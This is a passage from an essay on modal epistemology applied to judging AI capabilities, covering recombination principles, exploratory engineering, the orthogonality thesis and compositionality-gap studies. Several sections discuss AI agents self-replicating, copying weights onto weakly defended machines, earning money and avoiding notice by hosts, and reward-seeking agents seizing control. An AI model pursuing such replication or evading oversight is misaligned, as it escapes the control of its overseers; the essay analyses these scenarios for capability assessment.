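Van Inwagen built his argument on Stephen Yablo's 1993 paper *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* In Yablo's account, a claim is conceivable to someone who can imagine a world that they believe makes it true, and inconceivable to someone who believes that every world they can imagine makes it false. A claim can also be neither. Hartl (2015), in *Modal scepticism, Yablo-style conceivability, and analogical reasoning*, explains that van Inwagen and his defender Peter Hawke consider the remote claims to be neither, so Yablo's test can't decide them.

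A possible world is complete, and nobody can imagine every detail of one. Yablo dealt with this by distinguishing two ways of imagining a detail. Someone who pictures a tiger may count its stripes, or may just take it to have some definite number of them. In the second case, the person imagines the number of stripes "as determinate" without specifying it.

It is hard to say which details a philosopher may leave blank in this way. If every detail qualified, a philosopher could stipulate that the purple cow has some suitable DNA, and the test would exclude almost nothing. Stories about AI capabilities contain similar blanks, such as "the agent finds some way to avoid notice." This is harmless if avoiding notice is easy. But if the agent must also advertise for customers, the writer is assuming that it can do both, which is the point in dispute.

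### Hawke's safe explanations

Hawke (2011), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, developed this complaint into a "safe explanation" theory of when a possibility claim is reasonable. In its first version, a person supports a claim by telling a story that logically entails it. Each statement in the story must be less controversial, as a possibility, than the claim.

*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that this condition is too weak. Each statement in the story may be uncontroversially possible on its own, but nothing follows about whether they are all possible together. The modal gap therefore remains in a theory that was meant to be cautious. In *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*, Hawke (2016) acknowledges that his earlier paper ignored the problem of combination.

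The 2016 version uses a modally safe base, a set of statements whose conjunction is uncontroversially possible. A person can reasonably believe that a claim is possible if they know a story that entails it and reasonably believe that every sentence of the story either belongs to such a base or follows from it. Because the statements in a base must be uncontroversially possible together, it is no longer enough for each to be safe separately.

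A second objection in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* is harder to avoid. If the conjunction entails the disputed claim, it should be at least as controversial as that claim, so it is hardly a safe starting point. The later theory suggests a reply because it is recursive. Once someone has established a possibility by an accepted method, it counts as uncontroversial and can support further ones. A mathematical theorem can likewise be doubtful until someone derives it from axioms that nobody doubted. The reply works only if some accepted method can establish conjunctions.

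Hawke lists six candidate methods. Three of them are not rules for combining possibilities:

- **Actuality.** If it is reasonable to believe that something is so, it is reasonable to believe that it is possible.
- **Similarity.** If it is reasonable to believe that one object could have a property, and a second object appears relevantly similar, it is reasonable to believe that the second could have it too.
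- **Abduction**, or inference to the best explanation. If the best explanation of an established fact includes the claim that something is possible, it is reasonable to believe that claim. The method also covers claims of necessity. Biggs and Wilson (2019), in *Abduction versus conceiving in modal epistemology*, argue that abduction is a much better guide than conceiving.

Hawke regards only the inference from what is actual to what is possible as beyond dispute. It is also the most direct way to show that A and B are possible together, since a single case in which both hold proves it. Palisade's experiment showed that breaking in, copying weights and starting a replica are jointly possible on weakly defended machines. Anyone who extends the result to well-defended machines is arguing from similarity.

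*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* discusses the account of Sonia Roca-Royes, who sensibly holds that the fewer known cases there are, the more specifically they must resemble a new case to support a conclusion about it. But similarities can be hard to rank. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a book bound in red morocco leather is more like one bound in blue morocco or one bound in red calf. An assessor who wants to know what an untested model could do may face a similar choice between precedents, such as a smaller model from the same developer and a model of the same size from a different one.

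### Three rules for combining possibilities

The other three methods are recombination principles. Let A and B be any two claims, and let ¬ mean "not".

- **Property recombination.** If it is reasonable to believe that an object could exist, and that something could have a certain property, then it is reasonable to believe that the object could have that property.
- **Strong recombination.** If it is reasonable to believe that A is possible and that B is possible, and there is no reason to think that either is necessary, then it is reasonable to believe that all four of these are possible: A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B.
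- **Modest recombination.** If it is reasonable to believe that A is possible, that B is possible, and that they describe states of affairs that exist independently, then it is reasonable to believe that all four combinations are possible.

Property recombination would make it easy to defend the possibility of transparent iron, since iron exists and so do transparent things. Hawke's counterexample is that the rule also makes it reasonable to believe that Barbara Bush could have been Barack Obama's mother, since she existed and someone had the property of being his mother. According to Saul Kripke's influential view of origins, this is impossible, because a child of different parents would have been a different person. Hawke finds this view compelling but grants that some philosophers dispute it, and anyone who rejects it can also reject the counterexample.

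The same pattern turns up in arguments about AI. A given model may exist, and a different model may be able to carry out a month-long project, but it doesn't follow that the given model could do so, because the ability may depend on features that the given model lacks.

Strong recombination closely resembles the invalid inference from ◇A and ◇B to ◇(A ∧ B), but it is stated as a rule about reasonable belief. In Hawke's counterexample, A is "my car is black all over" and B is "my car is not crimson all over". Both are true, so both are possible, and neither is necessary because someone could have painted the car crimson. Under the rule, it is then reasonable to believe that A ∧ ¬B is possible, even though no car can be both black all over and crimson all over.

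The clause about necessity is meant to exclude cases where, for example, A is necessary and the two combinations containing ¬A are therefore impossible. It doesn't exclude cases where each claim could be true or false but the claims conflict with each other. And because the clause requires only a lack of reasons, it is easier to satisfy when we know less.

A defender could add the condition that there is no reason to think A and B conflict. This would exclude the car, since everyone knows that one surface can't be two colours all over. It wouldn't exclude the purple cow, because nobody has looked for the conflict there. An assessor who used the amended rule would infer "the combination is possible" from "we know of no conflict", the same mistake that undermined the argument about replication this year.

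Hawke rejects both of these rules and accepts some form of modest recombination, along with actuality, similarity and abduction. Apart from the counterexamples, his only grounds are that the rules he keeps are intuitively appealing and that he sees no positive reason to accept the two he rejects. The resulting theory is so strict that someone whose only relevant evidence is a long run of green emeralds is not entitled to believe that a yellow one is possible, even though emeralds and yellow things both exist. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the theory.

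Modest recombination also relies on the notion of "independent existence", a phrase Hawke calls a "black box". He makes no commitment about what independent existence is or how anyone establishes it. He suggests that it might be enough to know that A held because of one state of affairs and B because of another, and that those states of affairs were in separate regions of space and time.

### Lewis's version and its proviso

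Hawke took the suggestion about separate regions from David Lewis, who defended a recombination principle in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Roughly, Lewis held that anything can exist alongside anything else, provided the two occupy different positions in space and time, and that anything can exist without anything else. If a dragon and a unicorn are each possible, then so is a dragon next to a unicorn.

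More exactly, the principle concerns duplicates. A duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, which are those it has regardless of its surroundings. For any arrangement of possible things, from any worlds, some world contains duplicates of them arranged that way, "size and shape permitting". This proviso means that some possible space-time must have room for the whole arrangement. Without it, the principle would imply, for example, that a single world could hold more objects than any space could contain.

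Lewis describes which possible worlds exist, whereas Hawke's rules concern what a person may reasonably believe. Lewis's principle also has wider consequences, including some that Hawke would not endorse.

Lewis's principle gives little support to a possibility argument about AI. It allows duplicates of Don and Ron, each the tallest man in his own world, to exist side by side, but they can't both be the tallest there, because being the tallest depends on who else is around. Whether an AI copy earns its upkeep likewise depends on customers, and whether anybody shuts it down depends on hosts. The principle therefore yields a world with duplicates of a copy that earned money and a copy that stayed online, but it doesn't guarantee that the first duplicate earns money there or that the second stays online.

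The proviso also covers too little, because it concerns only room in space and time. A laptop and a bicycle fit into one room, but the person with $1,000 still can't buy both. Lewis also doesn't hold the laws of nature fixed. He followed David Hume in denying necessary connections between distinct things, so he would accept as possible a world in which a lit match touches dry paper and the paper never burns. His rule therefore can't show what anyone could reach with existing equipment.

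The same caution applies to using modest recombination to assess reachability. Events in separate regions may be independent enough to occur in one possible world, even though the actor who needs both can afford only one. For reachability, the events must also be independent in their demands on the actor's budget and in how other people respond to them.

### Does the doubt spread too far?

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct van Inwagen's argument from two premises. The first is that, testimony aside, we can know that something non-actual is possible only by imagining it in sufficient detail. The second is that nobody can imagine the remote cases in sufficient detail. They reject the first premise, and therefore the argument.

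That premise is appealing because of the idea that something is possible exactly when it is true in some possible world, where a world settles every question. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri doubt that anyone has shown that such worlds exist. They compare worlds to instants of time. Things happen during stretches of time, but every stretch might divide into shorter ones, and there might be no instants. Likewise, every possibility might divide into more specific ones without end. This doubt doesn't affect the two-world countermodel, which tests the logical form of an inference and doesn't require the worlds in it to be real.

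Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri add that even if there are complete worlds, knowledge of what is possible needn't begin with them. Someone could first learn that a thing is possible and then infer that some world contains it. They find no reason why people must reason in the other direction, though van Inwagen needs one.

They then ask whether his scepticism could rest on a different account, from Timothy Williamson. On that account, p is possible if and only if it is not the case that a contradiction would be true if p were true:

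◇p ≡ ¬(p □→ ⊥)

Here □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", and ⊥ is a contradiction. To test a claim, one supposes it is true and works out what else would be true. If a thorough search reaches no contradiction, one may accept the claim as possible.

A sceptic could object that any search for a contradiction in the idea of transparent iron might have stopped too early. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that the same is true of a search about Kennedy's dying naturally, so the objection doesn't apply only to remote cases. Failing to find a contradiction also sometimes gives knowledge. With a very simple theory, for instance, one may know where any contradiction would have to appear.

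Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri find one difference between near and remote cases. When people suppose that they drank one more cup of coffee today, they can hold fixed almost everything they know. The further a supposition is from how things actually are, the fewer of those facts they can keep. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that remote possibilities are harder to know, but not that they are unknowable. They measure remoteness from how things actually are, not from everyday concerns, because physics textbooks describe many possibilities that nobody meets in daily life but that scientists know to be real.

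This version of the doubt is directly useful to an assessor. An assessor who supposes that a single agent rents a computer can assume that hosts will keep treating customers as they do now, but can't assume this if 10,000 agents do so, because hosts would then have a reason to change their policies.

Hartl raises a different objection, that this kind of scepticism is either groundless or boundless. An example from Heimir Geirsson shows how it could be boundless. If nobody knows that a cow could be purple without working out its DNA, then perhaps nobody knows that a record player could be free of background noise without working out the technology. We might not even know that the table could be somewhere else, since nobody can describe its molecules in the new position. Hartl also finds the comparison with eyesight weak, because we can measure the distance to the moon but have no comparable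 measure of how far a possibility is from actuality.

Hartl would put the burden of proof on the sceptic. Someone who has properly conceived of a scenario is justified in calling it possible unless some evidence (a "defeater") removes that justification. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* replies that nobody has properly conceived of a purple cow yet, which is the point of that example. Some imagining provides no justification at all. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A person who doesn't know whether it is true can imagine winning a medal for proving it, and can just as easily imagine winning one for disproving it. Since mathematical truths are necessary, only one of the two proofs is possible.

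Hawke answers the charge of boundlessness by saying that experience supports ordinary possibilities. Someone can know that an empty mug could have held coffee without describing a whole world in which it does. Hartl objects that the similarity rule behind this answer is either arbitrary or already assumes that remote claims are doubtful.

*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* takes a middle position, in which people may leave a detail blank if the imagined case is similar enough to known ones. People have moved tables many times and the molecules have never prevented it, so the molecules can stay blank. The record player requires more detail, because although engineers already know how to cancel unwanted sound, someone still has to imagine fitting a sound-cancelling device to the player. For purple cows the nearest precedent is the mandrill, a primate with bright red and blue skin, which makes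 a purple cow slightly more credible but doesn't establish that one is possible. The paper states that it has no sharp line between a precedent that is close enough and one that isn't.

This middle position is more workable for judging AI capabilities than the extremes. Demanding every detail would rule out even trivial predictions, while Hartl's rule allows too many stories that skip the difficult part. The details that need to be supplied are usually about how components interact. An account can omit which town a rented computer is in, but it has to include how a copy can advertise without alerting its host, because those two requirements might conflict.

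### Two agents, and one agent with two jobs

Suppose one agent earns $170 in a week by writing for a magazine, while an unrelated agent installs a working model on a computer in another country. The agents have different owners, bank accounts and hosts, and neither affects the other. This example is about as close to modest recombination as real cases come. It is reasonable to believe both could happen in the same week, much as Pauly's axiom lets separate groups combine what each can guarantee.

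The conclusion is only that one agent could earn money while another installs a model. For self-funded replication, the money also has to reach the second agent before its bill is due, and somebody has to tell the first agent how much to earn. Each of these links needs its own evidence. Each also makes the agents less independent, since an investigator who traces the payment could find both.

One model doing both jobs is further from meeting the condition. Its abilities depend on the same weights, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. It also has one budget, one schedule and perhaps one account with one host. Even if it does the jobs in separate regions of time, such as on different days, money spent on the first leaves less for the second. The separation in Hawke's suggestion is therefore only a sign of independence, and an assessor needs further evidence about what the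 components share.

| What the components share | How they might conflict | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training one version to earn money makes it worse at installing software | Both results from the same version of the model, with the same tools |
| Attention | Customer messages crowd out the record of a half-finished installation | Results on each job while the model is also handling the other |
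| Time | The rent is due before the first customer pays | Measured times for each step, set out on one schedule |
| Money | Both jobs draw on the same balance | Measured costs and income for the whole pathway, with dates |
| Surroundings | Advertising leads the host to close the account | Survival records for copies that advertise, on hosts that respond normally |

The first row is sometimes easy to settle. If testers ran both component tests on exactly the same model, one set of weights can support both abilities. The other rows remain open because the model may have had a full budget and no other task during each test. A detailed design for the combined system might settle some of them before anyone builds it.

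Most of this evidence comes from testing one component with and without the demands of the other. Suppose 80 of 100 copies that stay quiet are still running after a month, and so are 78 of 100 that advertise. Advertising then seems to have little effect on survival, at least on those hosts, and the assessor has some justification for combining earlier results about earning and survival. If only 20 of the advertising copies last the month, earning and survival are not independent, and combining those results would be a mistake.

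But even those 20 copies prove that a copy can advertise and last a month. If each part is possible, independence is enough to make them possible together, but it isn't necessary. One component may also make another easier, as when earning money makes it easier to rent a computer. An assessor who finds that modest recombination doesn't apply loses one argument for the capability, but that finding isn't an argument against it.

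## Judging in-principle arguments that the whole is possible or impossible

Testing whether two components interfere with each other requires a system that has both. When no such system exists, people argue from physics, nature or mathematics instead. Some of these in-principle arguments are good, but a good one must give a reason to think the parts would work together or that they couldn't.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

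The engineer Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for designing systems beyond current technology. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains that exploratory engineers design products to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas ordinary engineers design them to be manufactured.

Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that nobody in the early 20th century could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be. He says those who studied the matter were confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

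A calculation with illustrative figures shows why they could be. An equation that the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 relates a rocket's gain in speed, Δv, to its exhaust speed, v, and to its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

Δv = v × ln(m_before / m_after)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a 100-tonne rocket would have to burn fuel until only 4.4 tonnes remained. If its tanks and engines weigh 8 tonnes, it cannot reach orbit. A two-stage rocket with the same starting mass and exhaust speed can, if each stage supplies 4.7 km/s and has tanks and engines weighing 8 percent of the rocket's mass when that stage ignites. The first stage burns fuel until the rocket weighs 20.9 tonnes, then drops away with its 8 tonnes of tanks and engines, leaving 12.9 tonnes. The second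 stage burns fuel until 2.7 tonnes remain, then drops its 1 tonne of tanks and engines, leaving a payload of about 1.7 tonnes.

The equation connects the parts by putting the engines, tanks and payload into one calculation. The design also has a margin. If the tanks and engines turn out 50% heavier, the payload falls to about 0.8 tonnes, but the rocket still reaches orbit. A margin like this partly answers van Inwagen's complaint about imagined scenarios with missing details, because an engineer doesn't need to specify a tank's exact weight if every plausible weight leads to the same conclusion.

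The method needs mature science. *Theoretical Applied Science* restricts it to simple designs with conservative margins based on well-demonstrated facts. Long-range weather forecasting didn't qualify because it depended on a predictive theory that scientists didn't have. Much speculation about AI has a similar problem. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more training, but they have no comparable formula for predicting whether the model will be able to run a business for a month.

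*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* extends Drexler's idea to mathematical models of AI agents. One example is a proof that several kinds of reward-seeking agent would take direct control of their reward signals, much as rats in a 1950s experiment kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits. Such a proof shows what a given kind of agent would do if somebody built it, but it isn't evidence that anybody can build it. The article acknowledges that these models may never lead to useful designs.

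### Molecular manufacturing and its black boxes

Drexler's main application was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would guide reactive molecules into place and build large products with atomic precision. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* covers the physics, then components such as bearings, gears and pumps, and then possible routes to the technology. Drexler also combined the components into a sample factory and estimated its output, waste heat and lifetime. The factory had to accommodate all the components at once, so his argument went beyond listing feasible parts.

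The physicist Richard Jones, who writes the blog Soft Machines, found no obvious errors in the book and no clear conflict with physical law. But he objected in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that many vital components remained "black boxes", meaning that the design stated what they did but not how they did it. He also thought proponents underestimated the effects of strong surface forces and of the constant random jostling of molecules.

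Black boxes are a particular problem for an argument about a whole. Until someone works out how a component operates, nobody knows how much heat it gives off, how much room it takes up or how it affects the components around it. The designer can't enter those figures in the budget, so the sample factory gives less assurance that everything fits.

Scale adds to the difficulty. According to an investigation by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* proposes devices that each perform over a million operations a second and systems that assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a single device performing a million operations a second would need 1.6 trillion years. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices, and the factory would have to supply,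 power and cool them all at once.

In a comment on Jones's post, the physicist Philip Moriarty observed that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the bond-forming steps outlined in the book. Experimenters have since demonstrated part of the first component. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) that they had added carbon and removed silicon atoms at controlled positions on a silicon surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites, at four degrees above absolute zero. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the company's researchers have also formed bonds between carbon atoms by repeated mechanical operations.

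These results weaken Moriarty's objection considerably but barely affect Jones's. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) divided the path to molecular manufacturing into five milestones: any mechanically guided chemistry, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Rintamaki counted the first as already achieved because earlier experiments had moved single atoms. The new results strengthen the case for that milestone and provide a little evidence about the second.

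### A possible machine and a possible route

Even a complete design for a molecular factory would leave out how to build the first one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler explains that a factory could make the parts for another factory, but this doesn't help someone who has no factory to start with.

He therefore needed a separate argument for a route, and in *Nanosystems* he looked for a route by working backwards from the finished factory to simpler systems. In the 2015 conversation he proposed starting with a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules, which would assemble itself in liquid. Engineers would use it to build more capable devices, and eventually dry factories that work with hard materials. Jones doubted the step from soft systems to hard ones. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about using microscopes to move atoms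 directly. A group of proponents, the Nanofactory Collaboration, dates the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to 2025, 33 years after the book.

The route to a machine has its own parts, or stages, and each stage must be achievable with the tools from the stage before. A missing stage can block the route without making the finished machine impossible.

Aeon's *No suffering, no death, no limits* conflates whether Drexler's factories are possible with whether they are hard to build. It points out that none of the predicted marvels have happened and explains this by calling Drexler's vision a chimera, a technology that "quite probably cannot exist". But decades without a factory are much better evidence that one is hard to build than that it is impossible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was more careful. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified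 no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable basis for predicting what future factories could do.

*Breakthrough Technologies* (Hein, Jankovic and Condat, 2017) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Nick Szabo for making such disputes easier to settle. Along with the design, the designer should publish a map of its uncertainties and a series of experiments that would progressively reduce them. Critics could then see which result would prove the designer wrong.

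### A whole that already exists

Jones accepted that sophisticated machines can work at the scale of molecules, because living cells are full of them. People similarly argue about AI that general intelligence is physically possible, because human brains are physical systems and have it.

This argument avoids the modal gap without needing a recombination principle. Listing language, memory, planning and so on as separate components leaves open whether one system could have them all, but a person has them all at once, in about 1.4 kilograms of tissue that runs on roughly 20 watts.

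To reach a conclusion about computers, the argument also needs the premise that a computer could carry out whatever processes give the brain its abilities. Philosophers dispute a related premise about consciousness, but this report defines a capability only by what a system can bring about. The argument also covers only abilities that people have, so it does not prove that anything could be far more intelligent than a person.

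Nor does the existence of brains settle whether a particular training method would produce a system with the same abilities. For a neural network, a program with adjustable weights, there are two separate claims:

- Some setting of the weights would make the network perform the task.
- A given training method, with a given amount of data and computing time, would find such a setting.

The brain supports something like the first claim. The second can fail even when the first is certain. Suppose a rule takes a string of 50 ones and zeros and outputs whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. A small network can compute any rule of this kind. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that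 for such rules this direction contains almost no information about which positions matter, so gradient descent is little better than a blind search through 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sets of positions.

However, a textbook method for solving simultaneous equations finds the hidden positions from little more than 50 random examples. Since the rule is easy to learn by one method and practically impossible by another, the claim "AI can't learn this" is incomplete unless it specifies the method.

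Evolution, itself a kind of blind search, produced general intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the search was easy. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* that only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to notice the result. We would find ourselves on such a planet even if evolution had failed on a trillion others.

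### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with few exceptions, any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI's only final goal might be to make paperclips. The exceptions include paradoxical goals, such as becoming less intelligent.

This is a recombination claim about great intelligence and, for example, a desire for paperclips. Supporters usually join the two through decision theory, in which a rational agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

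EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

P represents what the agent believes about the results of its actions, and U represents how much it values those results. Because the terms are separate, one can improve P without limit and leave U unchanged, or replace U with any other function. The formula shows that such combinations are coherent, but it doesn't establish whether goals and beliefs are this separate in real agents.

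Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how other writers use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could end humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise uses it to mean general intelligence, which is like a human's but greater, and the second uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. A generally intelligent agent could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so the second premise would need new arguments to cover such an agent. A purely instrumental agent might never become a threat. A chess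 program, for example, can be superhuman at chess even though it has no information about the world outside the board.

Writers on AI risk imagine a chess computer that realises it could win more games by seizing electricity supplies or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine is already reasoning about the world beyond the game. If it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, they see no reason why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning.

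Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider both thoughts without concluding that they are true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine measures value only in games won, then by that measure nothing matters more than winning.

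Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead must compare the two goals by some standard. Its current standard is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would usually lead to fewer of them. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. Changing would then serve the old goal best.

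The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that another goal was better. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This reply protects the thesis from counterexamples, but it also means that even a long record of making paperclips can't prove that a machine has that final goal, since a later change of mind could show that the goal was something else all along.

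Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. They might not be if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true, and adds that objective morality might not favour human survival anyway.

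Müller and Cannon are right that the thesis doesn't automatically cover agents that can rethink their goals. But the argument about risk requires only one reachable combination of great capability and a harmful goal, not the whole thesis. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that great capability always prevents harmful goals, not just that a capable agent could revise them. Some highly intelligent people have reflected on cruel aims and kept them. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage. Neither paper establishes how likely any training method is to produce a given goal, which is again a question about the route.

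### A proof that learning can't get there

Arguments for impossibility need the same scrutiny. Hein and colleagues describe the physicist George Gamow's objection to inertial navigation, in which a vehicle finds its way using only instruments sealed inside it. Gamow argued that errors would quickly build up because, under general relativity, such instruments can't tell acceleration from gravity. Engineers solved the problem with a control system that used a model of the round Earth to keep correcting the instruments. Gamow's physics was sound, but he had not allowed for building information about the Earth into the sealed system.

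Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a mathematical argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation but deny that this makes it practical to build a machine that thinks like a human. They imagine an engineer who has ideal data on human behaviour and may use any learning method to find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a human might. The program only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin.

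They prove that no fast method can always succeed at this task, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy after all. The proof works by turning one problem into another:

1. Take a problem that is already known to be hard. Given some data, decide whether a short program fits it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. Suppose there were a fast learning method of the kind the engineer wants, and give it the data.
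3. Test the resulting program on fresh data. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does.

A fast learner would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best "decoys" for human cognition.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds an unjustified assumption in the step from the theorem to this conclusion. The theorem applies to learners that must handle every data source in a very broad class, including contrived ones. Human behaviour is only one source, and nobody has shown that it is a hard one. To repair the proof, Guerzhoy argues, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for real learning systems' built-in biases towards some patterns over others. Those biases may suit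 human data, much as the model of the Earth suited the navigation problem.

The argument also proves too much, because its mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from humans. If the data were photographs labeled "cat" and "dog", the same reasoning would suggest that no machine could practically learn to tell cats from dogs, but machines have done so for years.

By late 2026, AI systems trained on data can hold long conversations, complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues could still call these systems decoys, but their formal standard requires only suitable behaviour more often than chance. A random string of words is almost never a sensible answer to a question, while language models give sensible answers most of the time. Conversation of ordinary length is evidently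 not one of the hard cases. No finite record of success could refute the theorem itself, because it concerns how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become longer without limit.

Whether a system is a decoy matters even less to someone assessing dangerous capabilities. Palisade's agents replicated, whether or not anything in them resembles human thought.

### Questions to put to an in-principle argument

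- What joins the parts? It could be a shared budget, an existing example, a formula or a theorem. A plan for self-funding AI that has none of these is only a list of components.
- What would each black box demand of the rest? "The agent finds customers" may hide a cost in money or in attention from its host.
- Is the conclusion about a finished system or a way of getting one? A set of weights that would let a model run a business may exist without any known training method that finds it.
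- How wrong could the estimates be before the verdict changed? If a plan works only when every copy earns $170 a week, and fails at $160, it has almost no margin.
- Does the argument apply equally well to something that already exists? If a proof that machines can't learn to plan would also cover children, it contains a mistake or needs to specify what children have that machines can't be given.
- For a claim of impossibility, which assumption would an engineer try to get around? A model that can't remember a month's work may manage with a notebook.
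- What result would change the proponent's mind, and could anyone obtain it now? A small experiment on the most doubtful step is often worth more than another round of argument.

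## Testing whether AI systems can combine skills they have separately

A model that can do each part of a task may still fail at the whole task. To measure how often this happens, researchers test a model on each part separately and then on the combined task. They use harmless material such as trivia, arithmetic and puzzles, because they can publish it and check every answer.

The usual measure is the compositionality gap. Among the cases where the model answers every sub-question correctly, it is the share in which the model gets the combined question wrong:

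gap = (all parts right, whole wrong) / (all parts right)

Suppose a model answers both parts correctly for 80 out of 100 two-part questions, but gets the combined question wrong in 20 of those 80 cases. Its gap is 25 percent. The other 20 questions don't count, because the model may have failed them by not knowing one of the parts. Some papers subtract one accuracy from another instead, so their figures aren't directly comparable with gaps calculated this way.

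### Early results and what changed

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that required combining two facts, like "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?" The models often answered the combined question incorrectly even when they could supply both facts, as *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts. Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that language models did worse on multi-step problems as the problems became more complex.

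Neither result describes current models well. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 newer models two-fact questions that Press's team had written, and had the models write out their reasoning. On average, the models knew both facts for 53 percent of the questions and answered 52 percent of the combined questions correctly. Most failures came from not knowing one of the facts.

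Written reasoning helps because the model can write down the intermediate answer and then use it. Without this step, even simple combinations can be hard. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts and tested them on questions that required combining two facts. The linking fact had never appeared in a combined question during training. A standard model answered almost none of the questions correctly. A modified model that feeds the intermediate answer back in as if it were a word answered nearly all of them when trained only on answers. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined.

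Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, measured the gap more strictly. They counted a case only if the model gave the right date for each historical event under several rewordings and also answered each sub-question. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters knew the dates about equally well, but their gaps when comparing two events were 0, 12 and 47 percent. The samples were small, at 17 to 25 questions per model. On longer questions, letting one of the models reason at length before answering fixed 23 of its 32 failures. The team judged that 28 percent of the failures it reviewed were scoring or format errors, so the measured gaps are somewhat too high.

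A model's failure to combine skills in a quick answer is therefore weak evidence about what it can do with time to reason. Combining skills can fail for at least three reasons: the model doesn't use a skill it needs, one step interferes with another, or errors build up.

### Skills that the model doesn't call on

Alazraki and colleagues wrote questions that each need one piece of common sense and one calculation. In one, a tiled kitchen measures 3.5 by 4 metres, a carpeted bedroom measures 4.5 by 5 metres, and the model must work out how much floor to mop. It has to recognise that people don't mop carpets and then multiply 3.5 by 4.

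The same 16 models solved both steps separately for 80 percent of these questions, but solved only 51 percent of the combined ones. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model had solved both steps separately. This implies that the models failed roughly 45 percent of the combined questions whose steps they could solve, a measure called the compositionality gap. People without special training did about as well on the combined questions as on the parts.

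To find out why, Alazraki and colleagues examined which of a model's internal units most influenced its answers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the units behind the combined answers overlapped by 39 percent with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3 percent with those for the common-sense step. They suggest that such mixed questions are rare in training data, so the model treats them as plain arithmetic. This is suggestive, but they analyzed only two small models. Prompting the models to break each question into sub-questions barely helped.

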